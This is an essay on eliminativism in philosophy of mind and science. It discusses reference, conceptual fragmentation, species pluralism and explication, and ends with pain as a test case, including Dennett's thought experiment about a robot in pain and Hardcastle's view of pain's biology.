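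Partial reference would fit the case of the man on the glass floor. If "belief" partially referred to A states and partially to B states, "He believes he will fall" would be neither true nor false, because he has the B state without the A state. Many people would probably hesitate to call that sentence true or false anyway. But partial reference fits emotion badly. If "emotion" partially referred to affect programs and partially to higher cognitive emotions, "Guilt is an emotion" would be true on one reading and false on the other. Griffiths would presumably reject that result, since he counts guilt among the things people correctly call emotions.

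### Stich changes his mind

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich withdrew his support for eliminativism because he had come to think that his own argument left out a step. He had argued that there are no beliefs because folk psychology is badly wrong, but this follows only if the terms of a badly wrong theory refer to nothing. A descriptive theory of reference supports that assumption and a causal theory does not, so an eliminativist seems to need to know which theory of reference is correct.

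Stich then asked what would make a theory of reference correct. One possible answer is that it captures people's intuitions about what words refer to. But those intuitions conflict in imaginary cases, and Stich thought the intuitive notion of reference was so idiosyncratic that it is hard to see why anything important should depend on it. Another possible answer is that the theory makes an early contribution to a science by describing a relation between words and the world that scientists find useful, but there is no agreement about which relation that would be. Stich concluded that there is no clear answer to whether a change of theory does away with the old theory's posits. This did not make Stich a realist about belief, because realists also need to say which words refer.

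He and Michael Bishop developed the worry in "The Flight to Reference". According to a review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, many debates about what scientific discoveries mean for philosophy contain unspoken assumptions about reference, as does Stich's own earlier work on connectionism. A philosopher might show that the word "belief" stands in a certain causal relation to some brain state, and conclude that beliefs exist. That conclusion also requires showing that a word stands in this relation to something only if the things it purports to name exist. The word "demon" may well stand in such a relation to seizures, even though there are no demons.

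Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, discusses Stich's own solution, which is to reject the step that brings in the theory of reference and ask whether there are beliefs without asking what "belief" refers to. Astronomers decided that there are planets but no crystal spheres without consulting a theory of reference. But Lycan and Pappas's point about sensations applies to beliefs too. Anyone who says in English that there are no beliefs is committed to saying that "belief" refers to nothing, so the same difficulty arises again, now about what counts as a belief.

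In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey replies that Stich's reasoning would make philosophers give up too much. Intuitions also conflict about what counts as a cause, an explanation or a person, yet nobody proposes to stop distinguishing persons from other things. He says eliminativists need only the fact that some words people thought referred to something turned out not to, rather than an agreed theory of reference. "Demon", "black bile" and "élan vital" (a supposed life force) are clear cases, even though philosophers disagree about why.

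This is a good defence of the claim that elimination can happen, but it gives less support to the claim that belief will be eliminated. If psychologists found that nothing in people's heads represents the world or guides what they do, belief would be as clear a case of elimination as demons. The discovery that Ramsey, Stich and Garon described in 1990 is much less drastic. A state that represents the world, responds to evidence and causes behaviour, but does not act separately from other such states, has far more in common with a belief than a seizure has with a demon. The clear cases do not settle whether it has enough in common to count as a belief.

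### When usage leaves the question open

Brown and Papineau explain why there are so many unclear cases. A concept has to include enough information to single out one thing, but not so much that nothing fits. Between these limits, its users have no reason to decide exactly which information it includes. Chemists do not need to settle whether having a nucleus is part of the concept of an atom, because all atoms have nuclei, so the word picks out the same particles either way. They would have to decide only if the particles turned out not to have nuclei.

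Brown and Papineau think that earlier usage left open whether to say caloric existed, so physicists had to decide. Physicists said that it didn't exist, but they could have said that it was a form of kinetic energy. On Brown and Papineau's view, astronomers had to make the same kind of decision when they found that there were no celestial spheres for the stars to be fixed in. They said that stars were not what people had thought, but they could have said that there were no stars, only distant sources of light. Brown and Papineau defend the same view of the dispute between physicalists who accept consciousness and illusionists who deny it, and they include "belief" in a list of other words that usage leaves open.

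The argument is more convincing for caloric than for stars. People had pointed at the stars for thousands of years, and someone who learned that they were not fixed to spheres would hardly have concluded that he had never seen one. People's usage can also settle a question that they never decided. Few people have ever considered whether a purple dog would be a dog, but the answer is obvious.

Brown and Papineau discuss a similar objection, that the persecutors at Salem would surely have stopped calling the accused women witches if they had become convinced that the women had no supernatural powers. Brown and Papineau reply that there may be strong practical reasons for settling an open question one way, but that these are different from facts about meaning. But if nearly every speaker would give the same answer without hesitation, it is not clear what more a fact about meaning would require.

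If Brown and Papineau are right about belief, an eliminativist and a realist could agree about everything that happens in the brain and disagree only about how to make a word more precise. But not every question about the mind would become verbal, as they point out in the case of free will. Whether we should blame people whose choices obey physical laws is a real question, and we can ask it without using the words "free will". Researchers can likewise find out whether memories act separately, and how many kinds of state guide behaviour, without first deciding which of those states to call beliefs. Experiments could therefore still test whether the category is heterogeneous, even if the choice between elimination and reduction were partly up to us.

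### Asking whether belief is a natural property

Posłajko's 2024 book replaces the question of whether "belief" refers with the question of whether belief is a reasonably natural property. Hensel reports that Posłajko takes three criteria for this from a 1983 paper by Lewis. Beliefs must resemble one another objectively and not just by convention, belief must explain things causally and not merely classify or evaluate them, and more fundamental properties must explain belief. Something can exist without meeting these criteria, so Posłajko can say that beliefs exist without being real.

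The proposal usefully divides one very large question into smaller ones that psychologists and philosophers can work on. But weeds would also fail the test for being a natural property, even though they exist. If "belief" is not a natural property, it could be like "weed" or like "demon", which refers to nothing, and Posłajko's criteria do not determine which.

One of Hensel's own two objections is that realists can protect belief by giving up whichever feature their critics attack. Jenson argued in 2016 that beliefs must guide both what people say and what they do, that a person's beliefs must be largely consistent, and that probably no mental states meet both conditions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, answering a similar critic in 2018, kept belief but gave up consistency, allowing that people may store contradictory beliefs in separate places. A man might have one belief that Marty loves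 cheesecake and another that Marty hates it, each guiding him on different occasions.

After enough concessions of this kind, a belief is just any internal state that has content and causes something. Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, has always accepted that there are internal representations, so by that definition he would also be a realist about belief. To avoid this result, Hensel proposes tying the concept of belief to the laws of folk psychology again, as Churchland did. In the illustration, this means restoring platitudes that realists have dropped, which makes it harder for anything to qualify.

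His other objection concerns natural kinds. Strict accounts require a natural kind to have sharp boundaries and a place in a single hierarchy, but even accepted scientific kinds such as water and tigers lack sharp boundaries. Looser accounts, such as Khalidi's, mainly require a kind to have properties that together cause further properties, and in practice researchers judge this by whether the category supports successful generalisations. Hensel thinks conventional categories can pass that test too. For well over a thousand years, physicians made what they took to be useful predictions about people with choleric personalities, whose hot tempers they attributed to an excess of yellow bile.

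Those physicians had low standards, so their success is weak evidence that the category could pass a modern test. But the example raises the original problem again. There have always been hot-tempered people, though excess bile isn't what makes them hot-tempered. Whether anyone was ever choleric depends on how central bile was to the word's meaning.

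## Replacing a concept, and when a science should drop a word

If usage leaves open whether anyone was ever choleric, we could say that nobody was, or that choleric people were simply hot-tempered. W. V. Quine thought the choice makes no difference when scientists have a good replacement for the old notion. He argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that to explicate a notion is to eliminate it. He used "explicate" to mean replacing an unclear or troublesome notion with a clear one that serves the same purposes.

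### Quine and the ordered pair

Quine's model was the ordered pair. Mathematicians often need pairs in which the order matters, as when (2, 5) and (5, 2) are different points on a map. A set does not record order, since {2, 5} and {5, 2} are the same set, so ordered pairs looked like an extra, obscure kind of object. According to *Quine on Explication and Elimination* (2020), many philosophers wanted to know what an ordered pair really is, and Quine cites C. S. Peirce as one who tried to explain it.

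Quine thought they were asking for too much, because mathematicians need only one thing from ordered pairs:

(*a*, *b*) = (*c*, *d*) if and only if *a* = *c* and *b* = *d*.

Kazimierz Kuratowski met this condition by defining (*a*, *b*) as the set {{*a*}, {*a*, *b*}}. Then (2, 5) is {{2}, {2, 5}} and (5, 2) is {{5}, {2, 5}}, which are different sets because only the first contains {2}. We can always recover the order, because the first item is the one that belongs to both inner sets. Norbert Wiener had earlier met the condition with a different set, {{{*a*}, ∅}, {{*b*}}}, where ∅ is the set with no members.

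Since Kuratowski's set and Wiener's have different members, (2, 5) cannot be both. Quine saw no point in asking which is the real ordered pair, because mathematicians can use either one for everything they needed ordered pairs for. We can say that ordered pairs turned out to be sets, or that there are no ordered pairs and mathematicians use sets instead. Quine thought these were two descriptions of the same achievement.

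He said the same about mental states. Suppose a bodily state accompanies every case of anger, and scientists can explain everything they want to by mentioning only the bodily state. We could then say that anger is this bodily state, or that there is no anger, only the bodily state. Quine denied that there was any real difference between these descriptions. *The mind-body problem and Quine's repudiation theory* (2001) attributes to Quine, and defends, the view that there are no mental entities, but he treated this as only one of two equally good descriptions. Tümkaya adds that Quine was not advising psychologists to stop talking about anger, and that he distinguished his proposal from the far more ambitious one of replacing psychology with neurophysiology.

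Quine's indifference makes sense when the replacement serves every purpose the original served. Everything mathematicians wanted to say about ordered pairs remains true when they use Kuratowski's sets. Nothing in neurology can replace demons in this way. "The demon left him when the priest ordered it out" is still false if we replace "demon" with "seizure", because seizures do not obey orders. The ordered pair therefore shows at most that we can redescribe a successful reduction as an elimination, which does not imply that we can redescribe every elimination as a reduction.

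The ordered pair is also a poor model for breaking up a category. Kuratowski's and Wiener's set-theoretic definitions are alternatives, and either is enough by itself. But psychology needs both Griffiths's affect programs and his higher cognitive emotions, because a psychologist who studies guilt cannot use affect programs instead.

### Rorty's demons

Rorty took Quine's attitude further in 1965 by comparing sensations with demons. He imagined a tribe who think a different demon causes each illness. Their witch doctors eat sacred mushrooms and see the demons beside their patients, such as a blue one for epilepsy and a red one for pneumonia. We can explain the illnesses without demons and attribute the visions to the mushrooms, so we conclude that there are no demons.

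The witch doctors matter because they seem to observe demons rather than infer them. Rorty was answering the objection that sensations cannot be eliminated as demons were, because people are directly aware of them. He argued that people can use a word to make direct reports and still drop it when a better theory comes along. On his "disappearance" version of the identity theory, people who knew enough physiology might learn to report their brain processes directly. Someone with a burnt hand would say that her C-fibres were firing and would no longer need the word "pain".

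Rorty knew that hardly anyone wants to deny that tables exist just because what we call tables are clouds of molecules. He thought this was because it would be very inconvenient to stop talking about tables, whereas people could easily stop talking about demons. According to Tümkaya, Rorty thought the difference between such cases lies much more in how we react to a change of theory than in the change itself.

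Convenience explains why people keep the word "table", but it does not seem to make it true that there is a table in the kitchen. If talking about molecules became easy, we would have no reason to conclude there had never been a table there. And if the tribe found talk of demons a handy way to remember which herb to give for which illness, there would still be no demons. Tümkaya concedes part of this when he says that we cannot plausibly reinterpret demons as germs but may be able to identify sensations with brain processes.

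It is also doubtful that "pain" would really have disappeared. If people who burnt themselves said "My C-fibres are firing" to complain and get help, we would naturally describe them as having found a new way to say that they were in pain.

### Method before existence

Tümkaya accepts that eliminating a word is not the same as eliminating a kind, but he disagrees with Ramsey about which comes first. He calls Ramsey's approach "inventory realism" because Ramsey treats theories as lists of what exists and asks which items to cross off. In Tümkaya's view, the philosophers who developed eliminativism were mainly proposing a method for deciding whether to revise, replace or retire a mental category when scientists get poor results with it. Any conclusion about what exists would come afterwards.

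He supports this with a history of the view. Wilfrid Sellars and Paul Feyerabend wanted to show, against critics who called the idea self-contradictory, that people could in principle give up their whole conception of the mind. Neither needed to show that anyone should give it up yet. Rorty likewise argued that it made sense to suppose sensations were brain processes, and left scientists to find out whether they were. Ramsey, Stich and Garon said only what would follow if certain models of memory were right. The Churchlands sometimes preferred the name "revisionary materialism", and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1988 that nobody could know beforehand how large the revision would be.

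If this is what eliminativism was, then Griffiths and Machery belong to the same tradition. They find that psychologists have trouble with "emotion" or "concept", and they recommend better categories. Tümkaya thinks they differ from the founders mainly in being less ambitious, since they deal with one category at a time and leave the rest of folk psychology alone. He adds that hardly anyone, not even Rorty, would count as an eliminativist on Ramsey's definition.

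Much of this history is persuasive, but the record is less uniform than Tümkaya's conclusion suggests. Cornman, who named the view, discussed it in terms of what words refer to, much as Ramsey does. Tümkaya thinks this began a long misunderstanding, but it means that something like Ramsey's definition is as old as the name. Tümkaya also reports that Quine kept his proposal separate from the replacement of psychology by neurophysiology, which makes Quine an awkward founder for a tradition that includes the Churchlands.

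The larger difficulty is that the founders could have been wrong about how much the distinction matters. Even someone who cares only about method has to decide what to do with the old results, and that depends on why the old category failed. Doctors once diagnosed "dropsy" in patients whose bodies were swollen with fluid. In 1785 William Withering reported that foxglove helped many of them but not all. Doctors later stopped treating dropsy as a single disease, because failing hearts, kidneys or livers can each cause the swelling. Withering's cases remained useful, and the division helped explain why foxglove worked for only some patients, since it acts on the heart. Psychologists who split fear into two kinds could likewise go back to old experiments and ask which kind each had measured. A neurologist, by contrast, could use a priest's records of which demons obeyed which prayers only as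 evidence that certain people had seizures.

Tümkaya is more convincing about the order in which researchers find things out. When a category starts to cause problems, nobody knows whether its members will turn out to be one kind, several kinds or nothing at all, so it is reasonable to look for better categories first and decide afterwards what to say about the old one. Churchland approached belief this way in 1981, when he asked only that people take elimination seriously. But researchers still have to decide eventually, and Ramsey's distinction is about that decision.

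### Why scientific words fragment

Researchers who agree that the things in a category exist may still wonder whether to keep the word. Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, ask why so many scientific words have ended up with several meanings. They list twenty, including "species", "memory", "attention", "health" and "concept". They think that in each case people assumed the word had one meaning, then found that it had several, each suited to different theoretical purposes and none privileged. They call this conceptual fragmentation.

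They describe a common route to it. Researchers ask "What is *x*?" and test each proposed definition against counterexamples. Nearly all definitions fail. Even "unmarried man" seems wrong for "bachelor", because it would make the Pope a bachelor. As rival definitions pile up, researchers begin to judge them by whether they are useful instead of whether they fit every case, and then find that several are useful.

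Philosophers' accounts of scientific explanation developed this way. On one account, to explain a fact is to deduce it from other facts and at least one law of nature. But we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, even though the shadow doesn't explain the height. An account that requires explanations to mention causes gets this case right, because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around. The causal account may fail elsewhere, but it is still a good account of cases like the flagpole.

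Taylor and Vickers expect most scientific words to fragment eventually. Scientists introduce a word when they know only a few of the relevant phenomena, then stretch it to cover similar but not identical ones they discover later. The term "boiled egg" has not fragmented because nobody has built a theory with it.

Fragmentation alone does not mean a science should drop a word. Taylor and Vickers propose two rough guides. The case for dropping a word is stronger when the word has more theoretical roles, because it is then more likely to mean slightly different things in each. The case is also stronger when more of an argument depends on the word, as in any dispute about whether something "counts as" an *x*.

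Taylor and Vickers take their main example from physics. Mathias Frisch argued in 2005 that classical electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and electromagnetic fields, is inconsistent. Gordon Belot and others disagreed. Taylor and Vickers think that Frisch and Belot meant only slightly different things by "classical electrodynamics", but that the theory is inconsistent on one reading and consistent on the other. Frisch had explained how he was using the word "theory". Taylor and Vickers conclude that careful definitions are not enough, since readers bring their own assumptions to a familiar word, and that Frisch should have made his point without using the theory's name.

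Taylor and Vickers would drop a word only from the discussions in which it causes trouble. Materials scientists distinguish how easily a material scratches, dents or breaks, and "hard" can refer to any of these. The word is useless in a paper where the difference matters, but there is no reason to stop saying that a floor is hard. Taylor and Vickers agree with Machery that "concept" has fragmented, but they use the word throughout their own paper because the fragmentation doesn't affect their argument.

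The number of roles a word has seems to be weak evidence of confusion. "Energy" is used in mechanics, chemistry and the study of metabolism, and it is useful in all three because it refers to the same quantity each time. Taylor and Vickers also think that dropping a word unnecessarily does little harm. That may be true of a single debate in philosophy, but researchers in different fields often find one another's work through a shared word.

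They suggest that Machery and Weiskopf disagree mainly in emphasis, because Machery describes cases in which the word "concept" causes trouble and Weiskopf describes cases in which it helps. This leaves out Machery and Weiskopf's dispute over how many generalisations hold for all concepts, which would remain even if the two agreed on exactly when to use the word.

Taylor and Vickers are concerned with confusion, so they do not need to show that a word fails to pick out a natural kind, and they advise eliminativists to avoid the subject of natural kinds where they can. They say that they are not discussing Churchland's sort of eliminativism, which concerns whether certain things exist. Tümkaya considers this distinction unimportant and presents their approach as a continuation of the original eliminativism.

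### Species

Biologists have long argued about what a species is. Darwin wrote in an 1856 letter, quoted in *Mystery of Mysteries* (2019), that some naturalists relied mainly on resemblance and others on whether animals could breed together. He blamed the muddle on "trying to define the indefinable". Marc Ereshefsky argued in 1992 that biologists have several good definitions and should stop looking for a single correct one.

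Odenbaugh, in *Threading the Needle*, explains Ereshefsky's reasoning with three groups of organisms, A, B and C. Each is a small branch of the tree of life with its own common ancestor. B and C live in the same ecological niche, and A lives in another. A and B interbreed, and C reproduces asexually. How many species there are depends on the definition:

| What makes a species | Species |
|---|---|
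| Common descent | A, B and C separately |
| A shared ecological niche | A; B and C together |
| Interbreeding | A and B together |

Ereshefsky thought that all three classifications describe real results of evolution. To avoid confusion, he proposed that biologists replace "species" with "phylospecies", "ecospecies" and "biospecies". In 1998 he argued that there is no species category, because the groups that biologists call species share no feature that sets them apart from other groups. He still accepted that the groups themselves exist. On his view, dogs are a real lineage even if "species" names nothing that they have in common with Douglas firs and bacteria.

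Brigandt (2003), in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, accepts several legitimate definitions of "species" but wants to keep the general word. He calls "species" an investigative-kind concept. People notice a pattern, in this case that organisms fall into groups whose members look and behave alike, and introduce a word for whatever underlies it. The word then guides the search for what that is. If biologists find that several processes produce the pattern, they need not conclude that the search was a mistake.

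On his account, such a word should go when two related conditions hold:

1. It cannot play the part in explanations and generalisations that people expected, so that each use is just shorthand for some narrower term.
2. The original reason for having the word has turned out to be a bad one, and the new terms serve purposes that have little to do with one another.

Brigandt argues that "species" meets neither condition. Ecologists, conservation biologists and biologists who study how new species arise can often talk about species without choosing a definition. The processes that Ereshefsky separates also overlap. Interbreeding, common descent and ecological selection often jointly hold a group of organisms together, and some definitions of species combine them. Brigandt adds that we need the general concept to say what the narrower ones are for. Biologists argue about whether an ecological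 definition of species is a good one, which they could not do if "ecospecies" and "biospecies" were unrelated words.

Brigandt's conditions are also useful for mental categories. Even if Griffiths is right that emotions fall into several kinds, it does not follow that psychologists should drop the word "emotion". He would also need to show that they could always replace it with "affect program" or some other narrower term. A psychologist who studies upset drivers probably could not, because the drivers' emotions may belong to any of these kinds. Brigandt's argument is weaker where the underlying processes do not overlap. The mechanisms behind a sudden fright and guilt about a birthday may be less closely related than interbreeding and common descent are.

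Ereshefsky later decided to keep the word "species" after all. He still doubted that there is a species category, but he pointed out that students learn the word in their first biology lessons and that it appears in field guides and laws. Taylor and Vickers reply that he considered only two options, dropping the word everywhere or carrying on as before. They say biologists could instead drop it only from the debates in which it misleads them.

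The United States Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to run programmes to conserve endangered species, and it lists more than 1,600 of them. Odenbaugh argues that nobody can have a duty to conserve something that does not exist, so if there is no species category, the law rests on a false assumption. He also worries that politicians who want to weaken the law might use this argument.

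Anyone who used Ereshefsky's work to argue that there is nothing to conserve would be confusing dissolution with elimination. If Ereshefsky is right, dissolving the species category leaves a threatened population of trees just as real as before, and officials can still protect it. They could not protect unicorns, because there are none. Conservation therefore gives us a good practical reason to distinguish dissolution from elimination.

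But this reply does not resolve Odenbaugh's second worry, which is that an agency with limited staff has to know which lineages to consider for the list. Lineages come in every size, from a few related organisms to all the life descended from one ancestor. The biologist Brent Mishler would decide case by case, which Odenbaugh thinks is unworkable with so many lineages. He prefers to keep the category and define species as the smallest lineages recognised in a legitimate system of classification. This would give officials a rule, but what counts as a species would then depend partly on which system biologists choose.

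### When a word misleads people outside the science

Taylor and Vickers focus mostly on scholars who misunderstand one another. Gough, who would give up the words "mind" and "mental", thinks we should also consider everyone else who hears a scientific word. His example is "theory of mind", which psychologists usually define as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees, and in 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues asked whether autistic children have a theory of mind.

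The term has since taken on several meanings. Some developmental psychologists use it for a body of knowledge about minds, and some neuroscientists use it for a network of brain regions. Autism researchers have used it for whatever social abilities are unusual in autistic people, or for basic mechanisms that help most children learn to understand others. A person could have one of these and lack another.

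Gough thinks this has caused harm. Some writers say that animals and autistic people both lack a theory of mind, and that having one is part of what makes us human. Yet the two claims rest on nearly opposite evidence. Researchers who deny that animals have a theory of mind usually say that animals respond to simple cues, such as where another animal is looking, but cannot explicitly represent what that animal thinks. Researchers on autism have often said that autistic people depend too much on explicit reasoning about other people's thoughts and have trouble using simple cues. Because the same phrase covers both claims, readers can easily conclude that autistic people lack something that other humans have and animals do not.

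The phrase also encouraged people to think that autistic people could not reflect on their own minds. When the neurologist Oliver Sacks first read the autobiography of Temple Grandin, who is autistic, he was suspicious of it for this reason. He later met her and changed his view. Other researchers have instead argued that someone who can describe her own mind so well must not really be autistic.

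It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the phrase. Many people were already prejudiced against autistic people, as Gough says, and might have reached the same conclusions from research that used other words. But his argument requires only that the shared phrase made the mistake easier and gave it some scientific authority. That is a reason for scientists to use different terms if they would lose little by doing so.

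He also shows that Taylor and Vickers's guides can miss a problem of this kind. A word might have only two meanings in science, each with a reliable test, and still mislead the public badly. But a word can be worth keeping even though people constantly misunderstand one another when they use it. Researchers define "wellbeing" in many ways, but they are all trying to say something about what makes a life go well, and if they dropped the word they would soon need another. Gough doubts that any general rule could take account of all this. He does not claim to have shown that psychologists should drop "theory of mind".

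None of these harms depends on whether the abilities exist, so someone could think all the abilities are real and still regret that they share a name.

### Carnap's conditions and Strawson's objection

If scientists replace a concept, they need a way to tell whether the replacement is good. Rudolf Carnap faced this question with "probability". In 1945 he distinguished two things people meant by the word: how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. In a passage that Taylor and Vickers quote, he hoped that the supporters of each meaning could develop their own notion "without wasting energy in futile polemics" against the other.

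In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap gave four conditions for a good explication:

1. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one for people to use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
2. There should be exact rules for using it.
3. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it helps us to state many general laws.
4. It should be as simple as the other conditions allow.

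The similarity does not have to be close. Carnap's example was "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could make far more true generalizations about fish in the new sense. They could have defined a concept closer to the old one, but it would have been less fruitful.

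Carnap's conditions help describe what happens when someone splits a category. "Affect program" is more exact than "emotion", and Griffiths thinks it will support more generalisations, but it is not very similar to the old concept because it leaves out guilt. A psychologist who wants to keep what was useful in "emotion" therefore needs other new concepts as well. But the conditions include no rule for weighing similarity against fruitfulness, so two psychologists could accept all four and still disagree about whether to keep "emotion".

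P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method often changes the subject. If a philosopher is puzzled by an ordinary concept, giving her a scientific one that works differently does not help. Strawson compared this to offering a physiology textbook, however excellent, to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things, but that a special task may need a more precise tool. This is a good defence of using scientific concepts for scientific work, but it does not quite answer Strawson's point, which was about people whose questions were not scientific.

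Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering, the study of how to assess and improve concepts, have given other replies. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people can keep talking about the same topic while a word's meaning changes. A seventeenth-century speaker who said that whales were fish and a modern zoologist who says they are not seem to disagree about whales, even if "fish" has changed its meaning. His view is plausible for small changes, but he has no precise test for when a topic has changed, and a critic could say that the dispute is about large changes.

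Other philosophers look at what a concept is for. Sally Haslanger, for example, has proposed revising concepts such as gender and race in light of our purposes for them. If a new concept serves the old one's purpose better, then in a good sense we are still dealing with the same subject. But many concepts have more than one purpose. People use "belief" to predict what someone will do, and also to decide whether that person lied or was mistaken. A new concept might serve the first purpose better but be useless for the second.

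One can also accept that the subject has changed but deny that this is a fault. Chemists changed the subject when they stopped asking how much phlogiston a metal contained, and they were right to do so. But this reply works only if the old question was a bad one, and Strawson's examples were not like phlogiston. A woman who asks whether her brother believed what he told her may be trying to decide whether to trust him again. A neuroscientist might describe his state far more exactly than the word "belief" does, but the woman would still need to know whether he had been honest.

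## Pain as a test case

A doctor who asks "Does it hurt?" wants to know how to help, while a neuroscientist may want to know what happens in the brain when something hurts. One concept of pain may not serve both purposes. Daniel Dennett argued that nothing can have all the properties the everyday concept requires, which sounds like an argument that there are no pains. Valerie Hardcastle and Jennifer Corns argued that pain is biologically too complicated, or too varied, for the everyday category to suit science. Because all three write about pain, we can compare their arguments to see whether the two kinds lead to different conclusions.

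### Pain that people do not mind

Patients who take morphine after a pain has begun often say that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. People who have had a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, say similar things. Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, argued that these reports conflict with two principles that most people accept, that we cannot be wrong about whether we are in pain and that pain is awful by its very nature. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

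1. If someone believes she is in pain, she is in pain.
2. If she is in pain, she is undergoing something awful.
3. So if she believes she is in pain, she is undergoing something awful.
4. Morphine patients believe they are in pain but are not undergoing anything awful.

The third statement follows from the first two, and the fourth contradicts it. We could save both principles by denying that the patients believe they are in pain, on the grounds that nobody who understood the word "pain" could apply it to something that was not awful. But we have no evidence that morphine makes people forget what words mean. This reply would also mean that someone asked whether she was in pain would have to answer, "I am if I believe I am, but I can't be sure what I believe."

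The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* describes two replies. We could weaken the principles to say only that pain is normally awful and that people are normally right about it, or we could deny that the everyday concept ever included the stricter versions.

Morphine may also be a poor example. Patients who have had morphine or a lobotomy still react normally to a sudden painful stimulus, and they probably still feel the unpleasantness of a lasting pain without caring about it. If so, the fourth statement is false of them. It fits people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, much better. They do not react even to pinpricks, small cuts or burns, yet they insist that these cause them pain.

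Asymbolia also causes trouble for the definition of pain that the International Association for the Study of Pain first formulated in 1979. That definition excludes any experience that resembles pain but is not unpleasant. Yet under the official note to the definition, we should also accept that people are in pain if they regard their experience as pain and report it as they would report pain from an injury. Someone with asymbolia seems to meet this reporting criterion without finding the experience unpleasant, so Dennett's conflict arises in a scientific definition as well as in careless everyday talk.

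### The robot

Dennett asks whether anyone could build a machine that feels pain. He starts with a program that only predicts. If someone types in that an anvil has fallen on a man's foot, the program outputs a description of the man hopping about, screaming, with a tear in his eye. Nobody expects this program to be in pain, just as nobody expects to get wet from a simulated hurricane. Dennett then describes how engineers could use the program to control a robot that trembles, whimpers, tries to dodge falling objects and says where it hurts. A sceptic will still object that the robot has no real pain.

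Dennett answers that a robot with real pain would have to fit the true theory of pain. If our firmest convictions about pain are inconsistent, no true theory can be consistent with them all, and no robot can satisfy the sceptic. But no human being could fit a theory that included them all either, which would mean that nobody has ever been in pain. Dennett calls this conclusion "outrageous" and proposes instead that we stop treating any feature of pain as essential. If scientists found a natural kind of state that normally produces the normal effects of pain, that state would be pain. Engineers could then in principle build a robot that was in pain, and Dennett adds that thoughtful people would not kick it, even before their intuitions had changed to fit this view.

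The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Dennett as concluding that pains, as ordinarily understood, do not exist, which makes him sound more like an eliminativist than he is. On Lewis's account of theoretical terms, a state that is nearly always awful, and that people are nearly always right about, would surely fit the ordinary concept closely enough to count as pain. Dennett is not an eliminativist by the four questions that separate elimination from dissolution, because he thinks that people have pains and are often right when they say so. But he isn't dissolving the category either, since the two principles would still conflict if every pain worked the same way. He wants to revise the concept, and his revision depends on whether scientists find a suitable kind.

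### Looking for a pain mechanism

Scientists once thought the body had dedicated pain receptors connected to a pain centre in the brain. In 1965, Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall replaced this picture with the gate-control theory. Nociceptors, the nerve fibres that respond to harmful or potentially harmful stimuli, send signals to the spinal cord, where a gate-like mechanism affects how much goes on to the brain. Activity in thin fibres tends to open the gate, and activity in thick fibres tends to close it. Rubbing a bumped elbow may help because it stimulates the thick fibres. The brain can also send signals down to close the gate, so the same injury can hurt more or less depending on the circumstances. Dennett mentions soldiers who seemed untroubled by serious wounds but complained bitterly when someone took a blood sample clumsily.

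In 1968 Melzack and Kenneth Casey divided pain into three aspects, each with its own pathways. The first is the pain's location and sensory quality, the second is its unpleasantness and the urge to escape it, and the third is the influence of attention, expectation and learning. This division helps explain the reports of morphine patients. Dennett suggests that morphine mainly affects the pathways for unpleasantness and leaves those for location and intensity largely intact.

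None of this rules out a mechanism peculiar to pain. *Eliminativism Redux* (Gligorov, 2025) reports a distinction that André Mouraux and Giandomenico Iannetti drew in 2018. A neuron is selective for pain if it fires more when pain is present than when it is absent. It is specific to pain if its firing rate rises when pain is present and never when pain is absent. A neuron that fires 50 times a second during a burn, 20 times during a loud noise and 5 times at rest may be selective for pain, but it is not specific to it. Specificity is very hard to establish because researchers would have to test every other kind of stimulus. Mouraux and Iannetti found little evidence for neurons of either sort, though sparse evidence from some animal studies suggested that the pathways for unpleasantness contain selective neurons.

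Neurons specific to pain may exist even though there is little evidence for them, and pain could have a distinctive mechanism without them. That mechanism could be a particular combination of activity in neurons that also serve other functions, just as the word "pain" is a particular sequence of letters that also appear in other words. Melzack similarly suggested in 2001 that pain is a characteristic pattern of activity across a large network of neurons.

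Some people are born unable to feel pain. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* explains that their other senses usually work, so they can tell that a surface is very hot or that something has cut them. They still have to learn which sensations are warnings. Gligorov reports that in a study by Salomons and colleagues (2016), other kinds of sensation activated the pathways usually associated with pain to a similar extent even in people who lacked nociceptors. Activity in those pathways is therefore not enough for pain, and a doctor could not tell from a brain scan showing only this activity whether someone was in pain.

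Those areas could still contain a finer pattern of activity that occurs only in pain. Baetu's *Pain in Psychology, Biology and Medicine* describes experiments in which Tor Wager and colleagues (2013) applied heat to people and used their brain activity to predict their pain ratings with high accuracy. In a later study, the part of the brain activity that did not track the strength of the stimulus still tracked the ratings. But a pattern that predicts pain from burns may not predict pain from stomach ache. Sabrina Coninx argued in 2023 that patterns of activity differ between types of pain and between people, and that nobody has found a universal one.

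### One complicated thing or many different things

A category can fail to match a single mechanism in two ways. Every pain might involve the same several mechanisms, or different pains might involve different ones. The first case doesn't prevent generalisation. A watch has many parts, but watches of the same model have the same parts, so a repairer who understands one understands the rest.

Hardcastle's argument in *The Myth of Pain* (1999) relies largely on the complexity of pain. She divides the biology of pain into a sensory system, which monitors the body's tissues for damage, and an inhibitory system. The inhibitory system shuts the sensory system down when a person is about to fight or flee, and makes it more responsive in moments of calm. She thinks our everyday talk hides this complexity by treating pain as a simple sensation, and that we should "scrap" most of that talk and start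 again. According to Gligorov, she would replace the everyday concept with two, "pain" and "pain inhibition".

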